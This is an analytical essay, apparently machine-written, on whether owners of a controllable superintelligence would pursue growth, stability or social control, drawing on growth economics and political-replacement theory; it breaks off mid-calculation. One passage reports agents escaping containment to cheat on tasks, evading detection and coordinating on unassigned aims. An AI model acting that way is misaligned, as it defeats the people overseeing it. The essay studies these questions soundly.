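# How the owners of controllable advanced AI would use it: growth, stability or social control

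## The scenario and the three aims

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most writing on its dangers concerns loss of control, in which systems acquire goals their makers never intended and pursue them against human resistance. A smaller body of work assumes that the systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend, and asks what those people would use them for. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, raised this issue in a 2026 interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He argued that even if researchers solved the technical problem of control, people might still turn superintelligent systems against each other in pursuit of wealth and power.

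Luhar's January 2026 essay *What if ASI Leads to Stasis?* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own and does not act on its own initiative. Its owners control it, and they use it to prevent change because change threatens them. If Luhar is right, the outcome is stasis, a lasting halt to economic, technological and political change, imposed by people who could have used the AI to speed up that change.

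This thesis depends on several claims, each of which could fail separately. Any system this capable may inevitably have goals. Owners may gain more from change than they stand to lose. They may want to stop change but be prevented by a rival. Or they may fear only some of its effects, such as a population with the means to remove them, and decide that they would lose less by watching and placating that population than by giving up new technology. An owner therefore has at least three possible aims: growth, stability and social control.

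### Superintelligence without goals

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered one account of how a system could be superintelligent without having goals of its own. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) treats advanced AI as a set of services, meaning tasks performed for a client, typically with limited resources and time. His standard example is translation. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it uses that knowledge only to translate a text, and the job ends when the translation is finished. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which includes the service of developing new ones on request. The services can produce agents, systems that act in the world to reach goals, but the rest of the collection works without them. Drexler also saw little competitive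 pressure on leaders to hand strategic decisions to machines, since speed matters less in those decisions and humans can judge the advice they get. That leaves a human owner in charge, much as in Luhar's essay.

Bengio's approach is to remove agency from a single, very capable system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. The design tries to preserve intelligence while limiting goal-directedness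 and affordances.

A later version has some mathematics behind it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor whose training data keep "this person claimed X" apart from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human writing and has less reason to imitate the goals in it. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens in the world after its release. They then prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

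P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any single score on the training objective, counting every predictor that random initialization could produce. C is the most that training could multiply that share. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and C to stay small because nothing in the training rewards harm. These are plausibility arguments, and nobody has measured either number on a superintelligent system. The paper also lists what the data-labeling step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

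*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs the research, contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, who tries to change it to get what they want. When the larger system has to act, separate code that people can audit carries out the action.

The main objection is that somebody writes that code, and a system without goals becomes part of an agent as soon as someone with goals uses it. The designers concede this, and Bengio and colleagues describe the process in their 2025 paper. A user asks the system what one should do to reach some goal, does it, feeds the resulting observations back and asks again. A government, for example, could ask how likely a general strike is next month and which measures would make one less likely. It could then carry out those measures, report what happened and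 repeat the question. Even if every answer is an honest probability, the government and its predictor together behave like a superintelligent agent with the government's goals.

The 2026 proof does not cover this case, because Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by humans from its scope, along with the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted harm from releasing it is too high, but in Luhar's scenario the owner decides what counts as harm and sets the threshold. Drexler similarly thought that seeking power and resources would only interfere with a translation service's work, but that human organizations using AI services would naturally seek both.

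So the objection refutes the idea that a system without goals is safe for everyone, but it barely weakens the stasis thesis. If anything, the thesis becomes simpler, because the only goals left to consider are the owners'.

The premise that AI is non-agentic is also stronger than the scenario needs. The scenario requires only controllable AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its owners intend. An obedient agent would serve them just as well, and probably better, since it would need fewer people to carry out its plans.

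That matters because the leading systems of 2026 do work as agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, although humans remained central to the work as a whole. Developers train models to work this way. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that "agentic training" teaches a model by trial and error to use software tools and deal with people until a task is done, and that the result behaves as if it were seeking goals. He wrote the essay in September 2026 after incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on aims nobody had given them. Current AI therefore fails the premise that it is non-agentic and only partly meets the premise that it is controllable.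 The scenario assumes that developers will close this gap, but they may not.

### What growth, stability and social control would look like

Motives are hard to see from outside, so it is safer to define the aims by conduct.

Growth means a continued increase in output and technology, whoever receives the gains. An economy that doubles every few years while the owners keep all of the increase still counts. Stability means keeping the owners' position and the world around them predictable, if necessary by slowing change or, at the extreme, stopping it (stasis). Social control means surveillance plus pacification, which is the use of payments, distraction, persuasion or fear to keep people from resisting.

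| What an observer could check | Growth | Stability | Social control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | New power plants, factories and data centres, even where they ruin existing firms | Maintenance and defence; new capacity mostly replaces old | Sensors, police systems, media platforms |
| Research | Broad, including fields that could upset the owners' own businesses | Owners close or license any field that could arm a rival | Heavy on predicting and persuading people |
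| Access to technology | Outsiders get strong tools, because their use raises output | Outsiders get old or restricted tools | Outsiders get tools that also report on them or steer them |
| Monitoring | Production, fraud, accidents | Laboratories, chip supplies, possible challengers | Ordinary people's contacts, movements and opinions |
| Transfers | Whatever keeps customers and useful workers going | Steady payments that leave everyone's rank where it is | Payments that rise with unrest or depend on good behaviour |

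The owners' actions would rarely serve only one of these aims. A monthly payment to every citizen could be a generous way to share gains or a fee for staying quiet. To tell which, an observer would have to see what happened to the payment when people protested, or after they had lost the ability to protest. Entertainment is just as ambiguous. Drexler foresaw "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm", and a product that did this would count as growth in the national accounts.

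Social control can serve either of the other aims. Growth will put people out of work and make others rich, and an owner who pursues it may want to monitor both groups. An owner who wants stability would need even more surveillance, because a ban on dangerous research does little unless someone watches everyone who could do the research, and that group becomes very large as technology spreads. Few owners would want surveillance for its own sake, so its presence alone would not show which aim it served.

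Growth and stability conflict more directly, but an owner could still combine them. One way is to pursue them in sequence, growing fast until no rival can catch up and then stopping. Another is to divide the world, so that weapons and medicine advance inside the owners' circle while everything outside stays as it was. Average output would be a poor guide to such an arrangement. A better test is how owners treat a technology that would raise output but weaken their own position. An owner who wants growth would let it spread, one who wants stability would suppress it, and one who relies on social control might release it with monitoring attached.

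The owners would choose between letting the world change and keeping it as it is. How much they control people is a separate matter, whichever they choose. Asking which of the three aims they would pursue is therefore slightly misleading.

### Who the owners might be

"Owners" here means the small group, private or governmental, that decides what the AI systems and their infrastructure do. Legal title helps a group exercise this control but is not essential.

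Companies hold most of the relevant hardware today. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A government could still take over. Stead and Hobbs list seizure by policy, force or coercion as a route to power, and they call the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

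The answer to Luhar's question may well depend on which of these people ends up in charge. Shareholders who own a slice of many companies gain when output rises, even if one of those companies fails, and they can sell shares they dislike. The head of a single AI company would welcome growth that comes from the company's own systems, but could lose their job if it comes from a competitor's. Heads of government have police, courts and an army, and some of them face elections. A slow economy may hurt them less than an invention that makes their opponents rich. These are guesses based on each group's incentives, and individuals can act differently.

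Individuals might also matter more than they do now. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Company leaders have depended similarly on boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could replace much of that coalition. The general population has also had leverage through its labour, spending and military service, and automation could weaken all three. An owner who no longer depended on these groups would have fewer people to satisfy. Evidence about how ruling groups usually behave would then be a weaker guide, because the outcome would depend on the temperament of one person or a handful.

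Specialists already take the concentration of power seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 participants in late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revised. Those who rated the centralization of power put its expected severity at 3.47 out of 5. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Of the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns. The study defines the risk as power and resources gathering in the hands of those with access to powerful AI, increasing inequality, but does not cover how they would use that power.

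### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has yet owned a controllable superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Saeri and colleagues say that without historical base rates, their estimates for a risk like power centralization are especially hard to calibrate. Asking likely owners how they would use such a system would not settle the question either, because they have reasons to give reassuring answers and may not know how they would behave with nobody left to stop them.

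The remaining evidence only partly resembles this scenario. Economists can work out in theory what further growth is worth to someone who already has nearly everything, and political theorists can identify when a ruler loses by allowing it. Both analyses depend on assumptions about what owners want. Experiments and surveys test some of those assumptions on real people, but with far smaller stakes. Arguments about rivalry and about rulers whom nobody can remove concern how much choice an owner would have and how long it would last. Some people argue that immortality would make such rulers cautious.

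The historical precedents include elites who faced new technologies and trading companies that governed territories. They had real power, but they needed soldiers, clerks and labourers, and the owners of a superintelligence might not. Oil states are closer in this respect because their rulers have an income that does not depend on their subjects' work. Existing surveillance and propaganda systems give some idea of what control costs and how well it works with weaker tools. Today's AI companies are among the most likely future owners, but they are making their promises while they still need customers, staff and the goodwill of governments.

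## Economic theory: what further growth is worth to an owner

An owner's interest in growth depends first on who receives the income it produces. Today workers receive most of it as wages, and capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40%. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would send nearly all income to whoever owns the machines.

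### Why full automation sends income to capital

Capital means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labour. A carpenter gets a lot of use out of a first hammer and very little out of a third. As hammers become more plentiful, each one earns less for its owner, while people who can use them become more valuable.

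The same thing would happen to a few families who owned every oasis in a desert. They could charge a great deal for water while it was scarce. If they all dug wells until the desert became a swamp, they would have far more water to sell, but the price would fall so far that their combined income would be lower than before.

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and the amount of it per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital's price relative to labour falls by three quarters, and its share of income drops from 33% to 20%. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price falls by only 29%, and capital's share rises to 41%. In general, accumulation by the rich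 lowers capital's share of income when the elasticity is below 1, where capital and labour are complements. Above 1 they are substitutes, and accumulation raises capital's share, which gives the rich more income to reinvest.

Most of the historical evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this robust at least for the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If labour were not the bottleneck, improving the machines would have paid better, since there are more of them.

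Full automation removes the labour bottleneck, because robots can do whatever workers do. The thousandth hammer is as useful as the first if someone also builds a thousandth robot to swing it, and robots can build and repair other robots too. Returns no longer fall much as capital accumulates, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100%. People might still work, and their wages might even be high by today's standards, but would be a vanishing fraction of total income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the wider literature and describes it as a robust result that automating production enough for machines to replicate themselves would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share.

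The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded stock and the poorer half hold 1%, so income that shifts from labour to capital goes mostly to a small group. The owners would also gain control over the growth rate. As long as labour is the bottleneck, extra saving cannot speed up growth for long, because there are too few workers to run the new machines. Once capital can reproduce without labour, the economy grows about as fast as its owners reinvest.

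### How far the argument holds

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share might rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that reaching 100% would require the return on capital to stay forever above depreciation plus whatever savers require for waiting, however much capital already existed. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If depreciation is 30% a year and savers require 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth building. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80%.

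This matters less to an owner than to an economist, because someone who receives 80% of the gains from growth still has a strong interest in growth. The hurdle also partly corrects itself, since machines become obsolete quickly only while technology is improving quickly. But Albrecht identifies a way growth could end without anyone choosing to end it. Owners might stop investing because it was no longer profitable, and from outside that could look much like a decision to keep the world as it is.

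A second group of doubts concerns work that machines cannot take over. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain in which slow, human tasks are "weak links", and find that growth accelerates very slowly with automation as long as those links remain. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks some of them will remain by choice. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift to a "relational sector", where customers value what they buy partly because a human provided it.

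Trammell considers this possibility in a follow-up, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which begins with the case against his earlier essay. Suppose people enjoy machine-made goods ten times as much as live human performances, but tire of both as they get more of them. If the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing while the number of performers stays the same, another doubling of those goods eventually adds almost nothing to people's enjoyment, while a concert ticket still adds something. Spending therefore shifts towards the performers until labour's share of income approaches 100%.

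He still expects most income to end up going to capital, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day earn nearly all income, since everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. That didn't happen because people invented things that no quantity of horses could replace. Concerts also take time that people could spend on ever better machine-made entertainment. Finally, some people may never tire of capital, because they want to extend their lives, fund a cause without limit or beat someone else's fortune. Once machines can build machines, a single person who keeps accumulating capital could drive its share of income towards 100%, however much everyone else spends on concerts.

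Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to the original essay within days in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises and calls this basic math. But he disputes premises that he thinks Trammell and Patel leave mostly unstated: that humans go on owning the capital, that they stay in control of AI far smarter than they are, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, even on the scale of galaxies. He argues that if AIs could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with everything.

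That part of the reply does not apply if we assume that the owners can control the AI. The point about property is harder to dismiss, because a deed to a data centre is worth something only if courts and police will enforce it or the holder can defend the building some other way. Mowshowitz also guesses that most limited groups of humans who kept control of superintelligence would redistribute something, leave inequality near its maximum, and want to stay in charge. If he is right, an owner would value more wealth only if getting it did not endanger the power that protects what they already have.

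### How fast a patient owner would want to grow

Assume for now that the owners collect the proceeds and expect to keep them. Each year they can consume their income or invest it in more machines. Economists name the standard solution to this problem after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who published the first version in 1928.

Consider an owner deciding what to do with one dollar. Invested, it becomes 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return after depreciation. Against that gain the owner sets two losses. The first is impatience, ρ, the rate at which satisfaction loses value by coming later. The second is that the owner will be richer next year, and a dollar means less to a richer person. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how much less: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ%. If consumption grows at rate g, this second loss is γ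 × g a year. It pays to keep investing until the return just covers both losses, so that r = ρ + γg. Solving for growth gives the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ) / γ

Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If the return were 30%, for example, and curvature were 2, an owner with no impatience would choose growth of (30 − 0) / 2 = 15% a year, and one with 3% impatience would choose (30 − 3) / 2 = 13.5%. Both could still live well, because the rest of the return would let the first owner spend 15% of the fortune each year and the second 16.5%.

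An owner's impatience depends on risk as well as temperament. A 3% yearly chance of dying or losing everything enters the formula in the same way as a 3% preference for the present, because both reduce the reason to provide for later. An owner who expects to live longer, or to hold power more securely, should therefore discount the future less and invest more. A longer horizon on its own favours growth, which is a problem for the stasis thesis if owners are supposed to stop change because they think in centuries.

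The effect is modest, at 1.5 percentage points in this example. Curvature has a larger effect, and doubling it to 4 cuts the patient owner's growth from 15% to 7.5%. But no amount of curvature brings growth to zero, so an owner who already has nearly everything still wants more, provided that it is safe to get. Under the Ramsey rule, an owner stops growing only when the return falls to the level of impatience, which is the same hurdle as Albrecht's.

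### When more consumption is not worth the risk

That proviso may be where the stasis thesis has its best chance, because growth may be dangerous, and the value of consumption behaves very differently from the value of staying alive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied the difference for over a decade. His models use a standard formula for the satisfaction a person gets from a year's consumption c:

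u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. When γ is greater than 1, utility stays below ū however much a person consumes. Jones sets ū using the risks people take for money, which imply that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of about $40,000.

With a curvature of 2, and average American consumption set to 1, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. An average American is at 6, and the upper limit is 7. Someone who consumes ten times as much is at 6.9, and someone who consumes a thousand times as much is at 6.999. Infinite wealth would add 0.001 to this last person's utility, while death would subtract 6.999.

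Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks what this does to the case for research. His first model resembles Russian roulette. In each generation, research either raises consumption by some percentage G or, with a small probability π, kills everyone in that generation. Research is worth doing as long as

G > π / (1 − π) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of one's own consumption. If γ is below 1, v(c) stays constant and research can go on forever. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, and at some level of wealth they should stop. Suppose a successful round of research raises consumption by 2% and there is one chance in a thousand of disaster. With a curvature of 2, people should give up research once they consume about three times what an average American does today. The owners of a superintelligence would presumably have passed that point long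 before.

This is close to an economic argument for stasis, but it assumes that research can endanger lives and not save them. In a second model, Jones lets researchers choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, such as vaccines or safer roads. Let β be the percentage by which the death rate falls when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1%. If γ is greater than 1 + β, scientists and workers move steadily into saving lives. Consumption then grows more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1% a year instead of 4%, but it never stops growing. Total output, which includes the life-saving goods, ends up growing as fast as before.

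Jones's estimates of β run from 0.10 to 0.29, so safety should take priority if γ is above about 1.3. Much of the research on asset prices and labour supply supports a higher value, and two studies of how the value of life changes over time point to roughly 2. However, some estimates of how readily people postpone consumption imply a γ below 1. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, as the model would predict, though Jones concedes that other things could explain the rise. An owner who reasoned like this would continue research but redirect it.

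In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In the simpler of two models, running the AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With log utility (γ = 1, where satisfaction has no ceiling), people should run it for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. With a curvature of 2 (γ = 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start under any of the curvatures Jones tried. He made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

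The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. Jones compares ordinary life, with 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate, with what the AI offers if it works: either 10% growth or a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption at once. He also considers an AI whose medical discoveries halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The 2023 working paper gives these thresholds for the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

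| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while doubling the lifespan raises it by more than twenty. The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to extra years, because they add more life, which is what the gamble puts at risk.

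Jones calculated these thresholds for a society at today's average consumption. For one person with 1% impatience, the same equations imply that a very rich owner should refuse nearly any gamble for more goods but accept a surprisingly large one for a longer life. With a curvature of 2, an average American should accept a risk of up to 1 in 14 for infinite consumption (the 7.1% in the table), while someone who consumes a thousand times as much should accept only 1 in 14,000. If the AI also doubles the lifespan, the acceptable risk rises to 30.4% for the average American and 25% for the very rich person.

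Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk when AI only raises consumption, but increases it when AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's calculations at a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that could be lost counts for more. With the gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. The 91.2% figure depends on counting future generations, who would also live longer. A very rich individual who values future years as much as present ones would accept a risk of about 50%, because doubling their expected years is worth an even chance of losing them.

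Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the AI is safer. But waiting is also risky for an ageing owner. At a death rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay carries almost a 10% chance of dying before the cure arrives. Once medicine has done what it can, the owner no longer has this reason to hurry, and further growth mostly brings more consumption, for which the owner should risk almost nothing. On these assumptions, the same person could reasonably push for fast progress at first and oppose it later.

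All of this assumes that the ceiling stays fixed, which Trammell doubts. In a conversation with the research organization Epoch AI, he argued that new goods can reverse the tendency of people to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The formula treats growth as more of what people already have. If research produced experiences that no amount of present wealth can buy, the ceiling would rise. If it doubled from 7 to 14, even the owner at 6.999 would have a reason to accept a risk of nearly 50%. Nobody knows how high the ceiling could go, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that in advance.

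Jones's results do not contradict the Ramsey rule, even though both use the same γ. A very rich owner gains little from growth but still wants it if it is safe. The same owner would give it up for a tiny reduction in the chance of dying, or of losing power if that seemed as bad as death. So even if owners have no use for more money, the stasis thesis holds only if growth is dangerous to them.

### Which owners end up with the wealth

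Owners will differ in patience, appetite for risk and what they want. If there are several, their average preference may matter little in the long run, because those who invest most will come to own most of the economy.

If two equal fortunes both earn 20% a year, and one owner reinvests everything while the other spends half of the return, the first fortune grows at 20% and the second at 10%. After 50 years the first is about 77 times as large as the second. If 100 owners start with equal fortunes, and 99 of the fortunes grow at 10% while the other grows at 20%, the owner of the faster-growing fortune has 44% of the total after 50 years and 98% after a century.

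Today such a lead tends to erode. As capital accumulates, returns fall and wages rise, new entrepreneurs overtake established fortunes, and eventually an heir squanders the money. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove the first two checks. It may also weaken the check from heirs' spending, because owners can put wealth in trusts that heirs cannot spend quickly, and AI agents may be easier than people to bind to a policy. A fortune could then keep growing after its owner died or lost interest in growth.

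Besides saving, an owner has to invest in a way that survives bad luck. The Kelly rule is to invest so as to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which amounts to maximizing its long-run growth rate. For example, if a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it, an investor who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly go bankrupt. One who stakes half each time will also lose money over many rounds, since a win and a loss together leave 75% of the original sum. Under the Kelly rule, the investor stakes 20% each time, and the fortune grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who stay close to this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

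So the eventual owners would tend to be people, or trusts, that started rich, spent little and took large but rarely ruinous risks. They need not enjoy consumption at all. Jones's ceiling would have little effect on an owner who reinvests out of habit or to stay ahead of someone else.

Under the Kelly rule, owners can protect their fortunes by staking less on risky bets, but an experiment that might kill everyone can't be scaled down. If it goes well, the owner who ran it pulls ahead of the cautious owners, and if it goes badly, the cautious owners die too. Selection therefore weeds out owners who gamble too much of their own money, but not those who risk everyone's lives.

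Selection of this kind needs secure property, so that wealth stays with whoever accumulated it. Mowshowitz's objection applies fully here, because if an army or a government can seize a fortune, control of the army matters more than the savings rate. A steep tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel recommend, would also stop this selection. They think such a tax might still be politically possible, partly because ordinary people could keep some leverage after their labour had lost its value.

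This process also requires several owners. If one group holds all the important infrastructure, no rival can outgrow it, and the outcome depends on that group's own preferences. Even with several owners, the process starts slowly. If two equal fortunes grow at 20% and 10% a year, the first is only 2.4 times as large as the second after ten years, so a slower-growing owner with an army has a good deal of time to try to stop the faster one.

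## Political theory: when rulers block growth, share its gains or repress

An owner who commands an army can profit from growth by taxing the people who produce it. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of dictatorship on this motive. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because the king owned the country and would fix it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson concluded that the villager was partly right.

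Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s and taxed it heavily, yet most people under one of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson's explanation is that a bandit who settles in one place gains more by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. The bandit also gains by keeping other thieves out and funding anything that raises taxable income enough to justify the expense. Olson calls this a "stationary bandit" with an "encompassing interest" in the territory, because the bandit takes a share of everything it earns.

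The size of that share determines how much a ruler will spend on growth. If taxes bring in a third of any increase in national income, the ruler will pay for roads and courts until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to national income, because that returns one dollar in tax. A ruler who collects half will stop at two dollars. By the same rule, the owner of a fully automated economy, who receives nearly all income, would stop only when another dollar of spending added barely more than a dollar of income. A planner who wanted the largest possible output would stop at about the same point.

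Olson also thought that rulers want much more than food and palaces, and that most of the harm dictators do comes from their desire for military power, prestige and territory. These desires are harder to satisfy than the desire for private consumption in Jones's models.

A ruler who expects to be gone next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson thought this gave subjects good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life. The king also had a reason to want his subjects to do well, because they paid the taxes. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Once machines produce the income, their owner still has an interest in output, but this gives the owner a reason to protect people only to the extent that they still produce some of it.

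### Why a ruler might block growth anyway

In the nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories, although both would have given them more to tax. Olson's theory implies that a ruler should welcome any invention that raises output. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain the resistance by the political replacement effect, in which an innovation makes a ruler less likely to keep power. In its scientific background to the Nobel prize they later shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists among the key implications of their work that countries sometimes end up with institutions that are inefficient for society as a whole.

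The people who stand to gain from a railway could offer the ruler a share for allowing it. But if the ruler loses the throne because of the railway, nothing forces the beneficiaries to keep their promise. A ruler who is sure to keep power doesn't need such a promise, and can let an old industry die and tax the new one. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore argue that rulers block change mainly because it threatens their power, and much less because of losses in a particular industry.

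In their model, a ruler can adopt a new technology that multiplies output by α, at no cost. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler with someone who would certainly adopt it. Replacement costs citizens a fraction of output that depends partly on luck and averages μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and γμ if not, where γ is at least 1. A high μ means the ruler is well entrenched, and a high γ means adopting the technology would make the ruler much easier to replace.

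Citizens whose ruler has adopted the technology will replace that ruler only if doing so costs less than nothing, as it might if the ruler is incompetent. Citizens whose ruler has blocked it will accept a cost of up to α − 1, the gain they are missing. If costs are spread evenly over a range of one unit around their average, the ruler survives with probability ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. Adopting pays if

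α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The left side is the higher income multiplied by the chance of being there to collect it. To illustrate, suppose the technology raises output by 5% and γ is 3:

| Entrenchment (μ) | Survival if the ruler adopts | Survival × income if the ruler adopts | Survival × income if the ruler blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.546 | 0.51 | Adopts |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.578 | 0.60 | Blocks |
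| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.630 | 0.75 | Blocks |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.840 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.050 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with almost no advantage adopts the technology because citizens would otherwise bring in someone who will. A ruler whom nobody can remove also adopts it, because doing so doesn't put their power at risk. The rulers who block it are fairly secure but could still lose power. Even they adopt it if the gain is large enough. With γ at 3, no ruler would refuse a technology that raised output by 50%.

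A foreign threat can also change the decision, because an invader is less likely to succeed against a country with better technology. For the ruler with a μ of 0.05, blocking is worth 0.60 and adopting 0.578, so the ruler blocks. If the threat is serious enough, 5% more output makes this ruler 5% more likely to escape invasion. That raises the value of adopting, relative to blocking, to 0.606, and the ruler adopts. The next ruler in the table would still block.

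Acemoglu and Robinson then add a rent to their model, meaning income from holding power that does not rise with technology. In the nineteenth century this included what landowners extracted from peasants who were not free to leave. A ruler with a larger rent has more to lose and is therefore more likely to block new technology. Blocking is less likely when the population is skilled, because new technology then yields more. For an AI owner, rank might work like such a rent, since growth cannot improve the rank of someone who is already first.

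The prediction that rulers are most likely to block growth when political competition is at an intermediate level has some statistical support. *Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) compared political competition with market-oriented reform in 102 countries between 1980 and 2005, and the results strongly supported the theory. But such reform is only loosely related to suppressing a technology, and every government in the data still needed its population.

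How much of this carries over to the owners of a superintelligence depends on why innovation endangers rulers. It does so partly by enriching their challengers and partly by making threats harder to predict. A ruler who knows which ten of a hundred regions are rebellious can send a tenth of the army to each. After an upheaval, the ruler no longer knows which regions are dangerous and must spread the army across all hundred. An owner who kept the gains from AI would not enrich challengers, and one whose AI could predict unrest would not have to spread forces so thinly. Both would bring γ closer to 1, the value at which no ruler in the model blocks innovation.

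Automation could also make blocking more attractive. Citizens in the model punish a ruler who blocks because blocking denies them a share of the gain. If the owner would have kept all of the gain anyway, citizens lose nothing when the ruler blocks, and α − 1 drops out of the right side of the formula. The first ruler in the table would then score 0.56 by blocking and 0.546 by adopting, and so would block, as the three rulers below do.

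Today's AI companies face rivals and governments, so they probably belong near the top of the table. An owner no one could challenge would belong at the bottom. A company that gradually gained that much power would pass through the rows where rulers block growth, so the danger of stasis may be greatest while an owner's power is large but incomplete.

### How much growth makes up for a risk to power

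In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler values income in proportion to its size, which probably overstates how much extra income matters to someone who already has nearly everything. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose next year counts for b = 0.95 times as much as this year. If the ruler freezes the economy, the chance of surviving in power each year is p = 0.98. If the economy grows at rate g, the chance falls to 0.96, which cuts the expected time in power from 50 years to 25. A ruler who values income proportionally, and starts with an income of 1, counts next year's as bp(1 + g), the following year's as the square of that, and so on. The total is

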